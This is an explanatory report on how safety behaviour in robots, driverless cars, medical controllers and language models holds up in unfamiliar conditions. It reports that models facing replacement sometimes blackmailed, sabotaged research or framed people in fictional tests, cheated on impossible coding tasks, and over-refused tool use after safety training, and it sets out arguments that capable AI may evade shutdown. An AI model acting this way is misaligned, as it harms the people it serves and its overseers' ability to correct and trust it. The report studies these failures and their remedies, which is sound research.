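A perfect filter is also much easier to define than to build, and learned filters have generalisation problems of their own. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *CrossSafe*, trained one filter on four simulated two-armed robots and tested it on a fifth. The filter reduced the fifth robot's collisions without further training, and training on four robots worked better than training on one. The same five tasks were used in training and testing, so this shows transfer to a new body but not to a new task. The filter also needs a description of the robot's body, because the same hand movement may be safe for one robot but swing another's elbow into an obstacle.

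Results are mixed when one filter handles different constraints. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), a general filter did better than separate ones at stacking blocks, where the constraints differed only in the block named. In a wiping task, it had collisions in 48% of runs, compared with 18% for a filter trained on that task alone. *AnySafe* (2025) gives its filter an image of what to avoid. When the forbidden region moved between two familiar ones, this filter recognised it, while three filters with fixed regions did not. Telling a system what is dangerous can therefore help it in new cases, although a region between two familiar ones is a mild test.

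### The same dispute about far more capable systems

A similar disagreement concerns future AI systems that could do science or engineering far beyond anything in their training. The terms in this debate are "capabilities", meaning what a system can do, and "alignment", meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intended. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), argues that capabilities will generalise further:

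1. At some point, an AI system will generalise well enough to master fields it was not specifically trained for, much as humans reached the Moon without evolving to build rockets.
2. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate thinking and effective planning, because those lessons have a simple common structure, as arithmetic does.
3. That structure does not determine what the system uses its abilities for, and nothing comparable pulls its goals towards the intended ones.
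4. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches the system off, so a more capable system has more reason to get round the restraints it learned in training.

Soares's main precedent is evolution. It selected humans for passing on their genes, but they came to want food and sex, and they invented condoms once they understood reproduction. Others dispute the precedent because humans still have children and have not died out. A commenter on the post also questions the link between the second and fourth steps, asking why a system could not become good at science before it became good at pursuing goals such as avoiding shutdown.

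*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 post from the company Goodfire AI, gives a more detailed reason for the third step, which is that models tend to correct flaws in their skills but not in their goals. Suppose a model has learned that answers to problems with logarithms usually start with a 2. If it uses this shortcut to design a bridge, its calculations will fail, and a capable model will look for the error and fix it. Now suppose that training meant to make the model kind also taught it to make people dependent on it. If the model notices this desire, it can judge it only by its other desires, with no failed calculation to reveal the flaw.

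The warehouse robot is a simpler example of this difference. If it cannot find its way, somebody notices that day because parcels arrive late, but a failure to stop for people goes unnoticed until somebody steps in front of it.

Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues the reverse:

1. Reward models, which score a system's outputs as people would, are often small additions to a large model, yet they work well. This suggests that judging outcomes is easier to learn than producing them.
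2. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume that it is bad. Uncertainty about how to achieve something has no such simple remedy.
3. Judging is generally easier than creating, as checking a proof is easier than finding one.
4. People seldom mistake bad situations for good ones. Their problems come mostly from not knowing what they want or being unable to get it.
5. Children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can bring it about.

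Millidge adds that people write about their values constantly, so a model learns them from ordinary text. The second premise is limited, because treating the unknown as bad is safe only where doing nothing is safe. Millidge also acknowledges that a system trained to maximise a reward model's score may find cases that the reward model scores wrongly, and that nobody has settled which values to instil.

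### What would tell the two arguments apart

Millidge and Soares could both be right, because their arguments are partly about different things. Millidge's premises concern whether a system can judge what is good, while Soares asks whether that judgement will control what the system does. In the customer-records test, for example, simple code could check for rule violations, but a student could still break the rules if nothing made it run that check before acting.

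Tests of moral knowledge therefore can't settle the dispute, since Soares expects models to do as well on moral questions as on any others and does not find this reassuring. A better test would give a system tasks unlike those in training and record both what it says about an action and whether it takes that action. If the system did harm mostly when it misjudged the harm, better judgement should help, as Millidge's argument suggests. If it often recognised the harm and acted anyway, that would support Soares's third step. Experiments on how far language models' safety training carries over have begun to provide such evidence.

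Such a test should also vary how independently the system works. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, traces much of the disagreement to different assumptions about this independence. If people review each new idea, they can say what they want as new options appear, and Millidge's argument is strong. But a system that develops and builds on its own ideas keeps creating options that its training never covered, which is another case of a policy leading itself into new states. Experiments can show such a system which of its beliefs are false, but not which of its goals are wrong. Byrnes leans towards pessimism and argued in January 2025 that the public models of the time could not settle the disagreement, because they did not yet learn in this open-ended way.

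The two arguments also differ in how soon evidence could count against them. If harmful actions became more common as systems grew more capable, despite good judgement, Millidge's argument would immediately be much weaker. If they became rarer, Soares's argument would be only slightly weaker, because Soares expects scores on alignment tests to improve until capabilities start to generalise far beyond training. Soares calls this inconvenient, and says the conclusion could change with a better technical understanding of intelligence, or if systems passed certain thresholds of capability without the predicted failure. Soares does not specify the thresholds and only hopes to recognise them when they come.

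## What has gone wrong with robots, controllers and driverless cars

Robots, medical controllers and driverless cars already meet conditions that their developers did not train them for, and researchers and regulators have traced some of the resulting failures in detail. Controlled tests are easier to interpret than accidents because the researchers choose what changes. After a road accident, it is often unclear whether the conditions differed from those in training.

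### A diabetes controller and its new patients

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight safe-learning algorithms on simulated diabetes patients. Each controller reads a patient's glucose level, recent meals and the insulin still active in the body, then recommends insulin or food. The main measure is time in range, the share of time glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. A second, the risk index, reflects how dangerous the highs and lows are.

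The study covers nine groups of patients: children, adolescents and adults with type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump, or type 2 without one. In each group, a controller trained on one patient and then treated nine others. The algorithms were meant to keep time in range above 80% and the risk index below 5.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
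|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

On average, seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patient and missed both on the new ones. For CPO, the time outside the healthy range rose from about 3 hours a day to about 5½. PCPO did slightly better on new patients, but it had controlled glucose so badly in training that it had little room to get worse. For the other seven, the change of patient mattered more than the choice of algorithm. The best and worst of them differed by less than 7 percentage points in training, while each did 8 to 13 points worse on the new patients.

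This is a mechanism shift for the controller. Patients differ in how strongly they respond to insulin and how fast they absorb it, and the controller observes neither. Two patients with the same readings can therefore need different doses.

The tests also ran for seven simulated days, while training runs lasted one day. If the training patient's figures come from one-day runs, the longer runs may have caused part of the drop, as with Bastani's cart-pole.

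### What the shield restored

Kwon and colleagues then added a predictive shield to the trained controllers. It works in three steps:

1. It takes the insulin doses that the controller rates highest and pairs each with every available meal size.
2. It predicts how the patient's glucose would develop under each pair.
3. If the prediction falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too close to 180, it makes that pair less likely to be chosen.

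The prediction model has learned several typical patterns of glucose change. For each new patient, it mixes these patterns in the proportions that best fit the patient's readings. This gives the shield information about how the patient responds that training on somebody else could not provide.

If glucose falls below 60, the shield blocks insulin and orders fast-acting carbohydrate, whatever the model predicts. Between 60 and 80, the researchers switched off the predictive check because small errors in that range made it recommend food repeatedly. The patient depends on the original controller in that range, part of which is already below healthy glucose levels.

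The paper also proves a guarantee for a shield whose lower limit is ε above the danger level. If the model has a probability of at least 1 − α of never overestimating glucose by more than ε during the period it predicts, then an action the shield permits keeps glucose above the danger level with at least that probability. Here the shield's limit is 80 mg/dL and the danger level is 70, so ε is 10. The model's average error over two hours was only 2.8, but an average does not show how often the error exceeds 10. The controller can also still choose an action the shield flags, because the shield only discourages it.

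| Patients | Average gain in time in range | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 4.5 points | −0.2 (CUP) | 8.1 (PPO-Lag) |
| Type 2 with pump | 7.8 points | 2.0 (PCPO) | 14.2 (PPO-Lag) |
| Type 2 without pump | 4.4 points | 0.7 (TRPO-Lag) | 11.8 (CRPO) |

By the paper's figures, 2 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and type of treatment met both targets on new patients without the shield, and 14 did with it. That is a large improvement, though 10 still fell short.

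The predictive shield did little for PCPO, because it can only choose among actions that the controller was already reasonably likely to take. A simpler shield with fixed thresholds sometimes worked better for very poor controllers, but it often made good ones worse. It gave a large dose for high glucose, the dose pushed glucose too low, and the food it then recommended pushed glucose up again. The predictive shield had a milder version of this problem in type 2 patients without a pump. Their glucose became more variable under three of the algorithms, even though time in range improved.

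Kwon and colleagues warn that acute stress or an unreported meal could make the predictions wrong. The controller and its shield could then fail together, since both depend on the same readings.

### A second red object

A change that looks trivial to a person can also make a robot fail. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) tested a robot that had learned from human demonstrations to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. During training, nothing else stood on the table. The robot succeeded in 38 of 50 attempts when the researchers added objects of other colours, but in only 4 of 50 when one of the added objects was red.

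The obvious explanation is that the robot had learned to find the cup by its colour, much as rule V finds people by their vests. This may not be the full explanation, because the robot still tended to move towards the red mug and often failed to grasp it. There is also no matching figure for the bare table, so we cannot tell from the 38 successes whether the other objects made the robot fail more often.

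The researchers had guessed correctly which change would be worse, but their simulated tests show how unreliable such guesses can be. They changed colours in five tasks and ran each new version 1,000 times. A robot that had to lift a cube did about as well when the cube was blue, but one that had to move a can did much worse when the can was lime green and the floor beige. Vincent and colleagues conclude that developers who make no assumptions about the shift have to test the robot directly in the new conditions.

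They also calculate how much a small test can establish. With 95% confidence, the ice-pouring robot's true success rate is at least 64% with the harmless objects and at least 3.5% with the red one. A user who needs a 60% success rate could accept the robot with the harmless objects but not with the red one. These limits apply only to the conditions tested, and they assume that conditions such as the daylight in the room don't change between attempts.

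None of this measures safety, since a robot can miss the cup without hurting anyone, or pour successfully but knock over a glass on the way. Developers could use the same statistics to estimate how often runs cause harm, but fifty runs without an injury would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 6% of runs cause one.

The distinction matters more for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements and can attempt tasks nobody demonstrated. Vincent and colleagues reanalysed tests of one such model, RT-2, on understanding symbols, reasoning and recognising people. RT-2 clearly beat an older kind of policy on all three, but the score was again the share of tasks completed. A robot fails the harmful household instructions in *Look Before You Jump In* by carrying them out, so a more capable robot could get a worse safety score.

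### From simulation to the real world

Robots that learn by trial and error usually practise in simulation, where collisions do no damage. A simulator only approximates friction, motor delays and camera noise, so moving the robot to the real world is a distribution shift, often called the sim-to-real gap. Vincent and colleagues note that learning from demonstrations on the real robot avoids this gap. But a developer without an accurate simulator has to run every test on real hardware, and robotics papers commonly report fewer than 50 runs.

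The usual remedy is domain randomization, which means training on many simulations whose properties vary at random, in the hope that the real world will fall within their range. This can help the warehouse robot learn to brake on floors with different grip. Its stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ is the grip of the floor and g is 9.8 m/s². At 2 metres per second, it needs 0.34 metres to stop when μ is 0.6 and 0.68 metres when μ is 0.3.

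Randomizing the floor's grip in simulation widens the range of conditions a robot trains on, but the robot remains untested outside that range. If every simulated floor had a grip of 0.6, the robot might learn to brake half a metre from a person, which is too late on a floor with a grip of 0.3. If the grip varied between 0.3 and 0.6, it could learn to brake at 0.7 metres, which is safe across the whole range but earlier than necessary on good floors, because the robot cannot see the grip. On a coating with a grip of 0.15, it would need 1.36 metres to stop and would still hit the person.

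Even within the training range, safety depends on what the training rewards. If slippery floors are rare among the simulations and the robot is trained on its average score, the best policy may cause some collisions on those floors because it makes deliveries faster elsewhere. According to Kwon and colleagues, researchers studying randomization have mainly measured reward and left safety constraints largely unexplored. Randomized physics alone also did poorly on the Hopper in Yu, Liu and Turk's experiment.

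The equivalent for the diabetes controllers would be randomizing the patients. Kwon and colleagues trained on one patient per group to imitate a lack of data, so their results do not show how much of the loss a more varied set of training patients would have prevented. Their shield would also have to carry over from simulated patients to real ones before it could help anyone.

### Driverless cars and school buses

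Drivers in Texas, as elsewhere in the United States, must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, driverless taxis run by Alphabet's Waymo repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that stops them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had been present for some time without causing this behaviour. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which most cars received in mid-September, then changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could classify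 itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the path.

If this account is right, the failure came from a change in the policy, not from a distribution shift on the road. The buses, their signals and the law were the same as before. Software engineers call it a regression when an update breaks something that used to work. There was arguably a shift inside the software, since the part that decides when to give way began to receive different predictions about the same scenes. A developer who tested the new prediction method only for accuracy could easily have missed its effect on that decision.

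Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Ekbatani (2026) reports in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that violations continued in Austin, Texas. The city's school district counted five after 5 November, when Waymo told it that the updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November. Later violations are stronger evidence. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test, and the district's transport director said that two or three more violations followed. By mid-January, the total was 24.

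One of the school bus incidents had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo car that stopped on 12 January 2026 for a bus with its lights flashing and stop arms out. The car asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

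In this case the car's caution worked, since it stopped and asked for help. But safety also depended on the person who answered being right, and that person was wrong. Changing how the car drove would not have corrected the answer, although the software could have been less likely to act on it while the stop arms were still out.

The regulator has since started examining the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars in November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the total number of incidents is confidential, that the NTSB is still investigating, and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

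NHTSA has not found that the fix failed. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, so more incidents could have happened after the fix than during those months, even if they became rarer per mile. Still, a fully repaired regression would not explain the later incidents. Some may involve mistakes by remote assistants, and others may come from faults that existed before August. Waymo's engineers found the regression while studying an increase in the rate at which cars passed school buses, which suggests that the earlier rate was not zero.

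The district had also asked Waymo to stop operating while children travel to and from school, a fallback that did not require anyone to know the cause. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) shows that NHTSA's head of defect investigations followed up on the request. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, Waymo refused the district's request and said that its updated cars already did better than human drivers in this situation. Human drivers in Austin do poorly, with a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year according to Ekbatani, but comparing their rate with Waymo's would require knowing how often each meets a stopped bus.

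### A pullover with a person under the car

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, harmed a pedestrian through a safety behaviour, pulling over after a collision. A human driver in a Nissan had hit her and thrown her into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) as it pulled over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two investigations that Cruise commissioned.

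| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The car's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian are consistent with a collision, but the software does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in view of the car's camera |
| −2.0 | The car loses track of the pedestrian, then detects her only now and then |
| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane; braking now would avoid her completely |
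| −0.25 | The car sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph and classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

Pulling over was meant to bring the car to what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of another crash. Leaving a traffic lane after a light knock on the side usually does lower that risk. But pulling over assumes that the car can move safely, which was false with a person underneath. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports the same finding from the engineering firm Exponent, that the wrong classification led the car to pull over.

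It is less clear that the Cruise accident involved a distribution shift. The streets, traffic and physics were ordinary. A very rare event can come from the same distribution as the training data, and a single accident cannot show that such events had become more common. Cruise's staff said it was unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a collision, which suggests that they had not prepared for one. Koopman replies that crashes caused by other drivers are to be expected, and that a driverless car must respond reasonably to nearly all of them.

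The car also made mistakes in ordinary situations. It accelerated the whole time the pedestrian was crossing its lane because it predicted she would be gone when it arrived, although California law requires drivers to slow down. After the impact, it had several signs that something was wrong: the pedestrian had just disappeared from its tracking, a side camera showed her legs, and a wheel was spinning against her body. The spinning wheel eventually triggered a stop. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

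The safest action was therefore familiar and available, since the car had already stopped and only had to stay there. Its remote assistants connected within five seconds, but the car had waited only about a twentieth of a second before moving. As with the imitators that drift from their expert's path, one wrong judgement led to an action that put the car in a worse state. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed a remote assistant's approval before moving again.

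Exponent found no hardware or software that had failed to work as designed, so a search for broken components would not have found this danger. Cruise's handling of the accident made matters worse. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later said that one reason the state gave was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident.

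### A city full of dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several stopped cars with their hazard lights flashing.

The cars had encountered dark traffic lights before. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that they treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the power cut. But a car sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The power cut produced so many of these requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited for answers while traffic built up around them.

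This is the clearest shift of the three road cases. It has the form of a covariate shift, because dark lights had become far more common while the right response to them had not changed. Little was unfamiliar to a single car, but help no longer arrived quickly, because its speed depends on what all the other cars are doing.

Such a system can fail suddenly when requests increase. Suppose ten assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so that together they answer 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, most cars wait only seconds. If requests rise by two thirds, to 25 a minute, the queue grows by five every minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting and a new request has to wait 15 minutes.

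Waymo says it set up these checks out of caution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. A test with one car or a small fleet would have supported that view. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society also points out that some stalled cars were blocking others, which may be hard to resolve if the company treats each car as independent and not as part of a larger system.

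Stopping can also cause harm when a whole fleet does it. Waymo eventually suspended its service and had the cars park so they would not add to the congestion or obstruct emergency vehicles. It is now giving the cars information about regional power cuts so they can cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. That should reduce requests for human checks, but it also removes some checks that the company once thought necessary.

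Two later recalls involve more typical kinds of unfamiliar situation, in which the road itself differed from its normal state, unlike in the school bus case. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) followed an incident on 20 April 2026 in which an empty Waymo car encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns freeway roadworks, and the remedy makes cars better at recognising them and slows a car down when it may be in one.

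### Waymo's overall record

Waymo responds to such incidents by saying that its cars are much safer overall than human drivers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* quotes company figures showing 80% fewer crashes that cause injury and 91% fewer that cause serious injury. Waymo also reports 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. At the time of the power cut, its cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver.

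This is substantial evidence that the cars' safety behaviours survive ordinary variation. Over that distance, they will have met many combinations of weather, traffic and human error that no training set contained exactly. If every unfamiliar detail were dangerous, the record would be much worse. However, the figures come from the company itself and cover only the places and conditions in which it chose to operate.

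Injury rates are also a poor measure of the failures described above. None of the 12 citations in the school-bus recall involved a collision, so a count of injuries would not include those events, or a car that blocks a fire engine without touching it. The average can also hide a rare failure, such as the robot driving at people who step out from behind a rack.

For the worst accidents, even 100 million miles is a small sample. If Waymo's cars had driven that far without a major accident, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the expected number over that distance is below about 3, which is thirty times the limit that Held and colleagues suggested. Confirming that limit would take about three billion miles without a major accident.

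Waymo's total mileage also combines many software releases, so it may not reflect how the software now on the road behaves. The August 2025 release changed how the cars behaved around school buses within weeks. A long record under earlier software is a good reason to trust the company's methods, but each update needs its own tests of the situations where a mistake could injure someone.

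## How far the safety training of language models carries over

Developers created a distribution shift when they connected chat models to tools. A chat model can only produce text, so much of its safety training concerns which requests to refuse. In an agentic setting, the same model reads files, runs code and sends messages over many steps, and it can do harm that nobody requested. In 2024, researchers found that models that refused harmful requests in chat often carried out the same requests when acting as agents, even without a jailbreak.

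Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, list four differences that could explain this gap:

- **Inputs.** A chat prompt usually states the moral question plainly. An agent may have to infer it from a stream of emails, files and messages about lunch.
- **Outputs.** Tools allow far more actions than a text answer does, and steps that each look harmless can add up to a harmful plan.
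- **Interaction.** An agent responds to the results of its own actions, so it can lead itself into states that its training never covered.
- **Processing.** The software around the model, called a scaffold, adds memory, planning and instructions of its own.

Most of this is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct behaviour stays the same. Blackmail is as wrong in an agent's email as in a chat answer. Training in one scaffold may not solve the problem, because customers build their own scaffolds. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary, but a more controlled comparison supports them. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compared models with and without tools under identical prompts and policies. Models that had followed the rules in text committed violations when given access to tools.

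Training on examples of safe tool use is the obvious remedy, but it can make a model worse at its tasks. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that such training cut a small model's score on multi-step tool tasks from 64% to 17%, because the model had learned to refuse or avoid tool calls. *AgentBoundary* (2026), a benchmark of 2,787 groups of related tasks, tests whether agents complete authorised work and block hidden harm. No system it tested was consistently good at both.

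### Training on near-copies and training on advice

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied the gap after its Claude 4 models failed a set of tests based on fictional scenarios. In one of them, an AI that handles a company's email learns that an employee is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations: the safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the training for other skills had caused it, or the safety training had not covered situations of this kind.

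Kutasov and colleagues concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible for the bad behaviour. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety examples were chat conversations without tools. Further reinforcement learning reduced the bad behaviour, which would be surprising if reinforcement learning had caused it. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They suspect that in situations safety training doesn't cover, a model relies on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs.

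The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it took the unethical option in three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime.

| Extra training data | Tokens | Unethical option taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, chosen for correct actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies whose responses also gave ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
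| A larger set of near-copies with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

For the near-copies, Claude generated scenarios with the same structure as the tests, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted the temptation. Training on these transcripts reduced the failure rate only to 15%. To get responses that included reasons, the researchers told the model to think carefully about its role while writing them, then deleted the instruction before training. In these responses, the AI still resisted every temptation but also discussed its values.

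The results were similar when the researchers cut each set to 8,000 transcripts, so differences in the amount of data don't explain the improvement. But the most effective instruction also told the model to oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of these particular reasons.

The advice data looked quite different from the tests, because a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, without any tools. One scenario concerned a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes the character and values Claude should have. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the failure rate was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. So most of the benefit came from the quality of the answers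 rather than the topic of the conversations.

Training on 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies on the three tests, and better on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training on near-copies had improved the test results without a similar improvement elsewhere, which can hide a failure. Suppose the warehouse developer saw the robot miss people at site C and added images from site C to its training. The robot would then pass a test at site C, but the result would no longer indicate how it behaves at sites it has never seen. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on near-copies and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

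Training on a large set of documents about the constitution, combined with stories about admirable AIs, also cut the blackmail rate of another experimental model from 65% to 19%. Adding descriptions of tools to chat exercises sped up improvement on the tests, even though the exercises never required the tools. The benefits of documents and good examples lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests cover a limited set of failures, that they worked mostly with small and medium-sized models, and that they do not fully understand why the methods work.

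### Two results from OpenAI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) had already tried changing a model's behaviour through documents alone. In *Alignment Pretraining*, they trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text that included about 1% synthetic articles, papers and stories in which AIs resist temptation. When asked to choose between a good and a bad action, a model trained this way chose the bad one 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the extra documents. On questions that matched none of the documents, the figures were 6% and 40%.

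OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested some of the same documents on a model similar to the company's o4-mini. Midtraining is an extra stage between a model's first training on general text and its training as an assistant. One version received 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, a second received the same amount about badly behaved AIs, and a third received neither. All three then trained on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. None received safety training, which could have obscured the effect of the documents.

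The effect faded as the tests became less like the documents:

- On Tice and colleagues' questions, the model trained on good examples did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on questions that matched none of the documents.
- On most of the chat tests, the good and bad documents gave similar scores, and both versions did at least as well as the model that had received neither.
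- On agentic tests, which included secretly breaking rules and cheating on impossible coding tasks, the average scores of the three versions did not differ significantly.

Oddly, documents about bad AIs sometimes improved behaviour. OpenAI has no firm explanation, but suggests that either kind of document may make AI misconduct a more prominent topic for the model, so that it learns good conduct more easily in later training.

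In June, a different team at OpenAI reported much wider effects from rewarding good conduct directly (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*). They wrote criteria for 15 traits, such as honesty, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. They then generated difficult conversations in 12 fields, including law, health and engineering, and rewarded the model for answers that met the criteria. These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data. The team trained a comparison model with the same amount of computation on ordinary data alone.

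The model trained on these traits scored higher on 44 of 53 outside tests, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. In a stricter experiment, the 5% consisted entirely of health conversations, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 non-health tests. On impossible coding tasks, for example, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.

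The improvement depended on the reward. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the general set of conversations but rewarded ordinary helpfulness, none of ten representative tests improved significantly, whereas seven did with the original reward. The model trained with the original reward also refused more often, in 23.9% of cases on the alignment tests compared with 13.2%, and in 2.7% of everyday chats compared with 1.5%. But refusals do not explain the whole gain, because the model also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered.

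On the 16 tests based on real use, the average gain was only 3.6 points. The overall average may therefore overstate the benefit in practice, although these tests may have left less room for improvement. Jagadeesh and colleagues add that the outside tests may be more familiar than they look. A test for cheating in code and a conversation about honest medical advice have different subjects, but both may depend on a general tendency towards honesty.

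### Documents that explain the rules

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train models on documents to influence what they learn from later examples. A model spec is a company's description of how its model should behave. In a small demonstration, they trained two models on identical chats that expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. They had first trained one model on documents that explained these preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a fondness for American things. The first model then preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

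They then applied the method to tests like Anthropic's, in which an email agent learns that it may be replaced. The documents explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and the later training used simple chats.

| Model | No extra training | Chat examples with written reasoning | Documents, then chat examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

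The figures are rates of unethical action. Neither the documents nor the chat examples alone came close to the combined result. But with far more chat examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3 did almost as well without the documents.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) found that the effect of such documents can be fragile. The researchers had models assign ships' crews to trade routes in an invented world. One group of models read documents about dispatchers who followed a charter of fairness rules, and another read about dispatchers who maximised profit. The researchers then trained both groups on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the models trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when the researchers replaced 164 of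 the examples (2%) with ones where the dispatcher chose profit over the charter.

This is less surprising given how well each rule fits the examples. When all the examples are ambiguous, both rules fit perfectly, so the documents can determine which one the model learns. After the change, the profit rule still fits every example, but the charter rule is wrong in 2% of them. Training that minimises error therefore favours the profit rule, just as data from site A favoured the vest rule. In this experiment, the documents determined which rule the model learned when the examples fit both, but did little to preserve that rule when some examples contradicted it.

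The change was also hard to detect by asking the model. In chat, the two versions of the charter model described and endorsed the charter about equally. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, a model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then chose the cheaper crew. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or ignored them.

Baines and colleagues also tested rules that the later examples did not demonstrate. The documents raised compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gains were smaller when the documents described the rules without giving worked examples. They ran most versions only once, and they copied public methods, which they expect are worse than the ones companies have.

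### Why the results differ

| Study | Main training data | Later training | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Documents about AIs that behave well | Chat and general safety examples | Large gain on multiple-choice questions |
| OpenAI | Some of the same documents | Reasoning tasks only | No significant average gain on agentic tests |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Advice with reasons, or documents and stories | Varied by experiment | Large gain on agentic tests |
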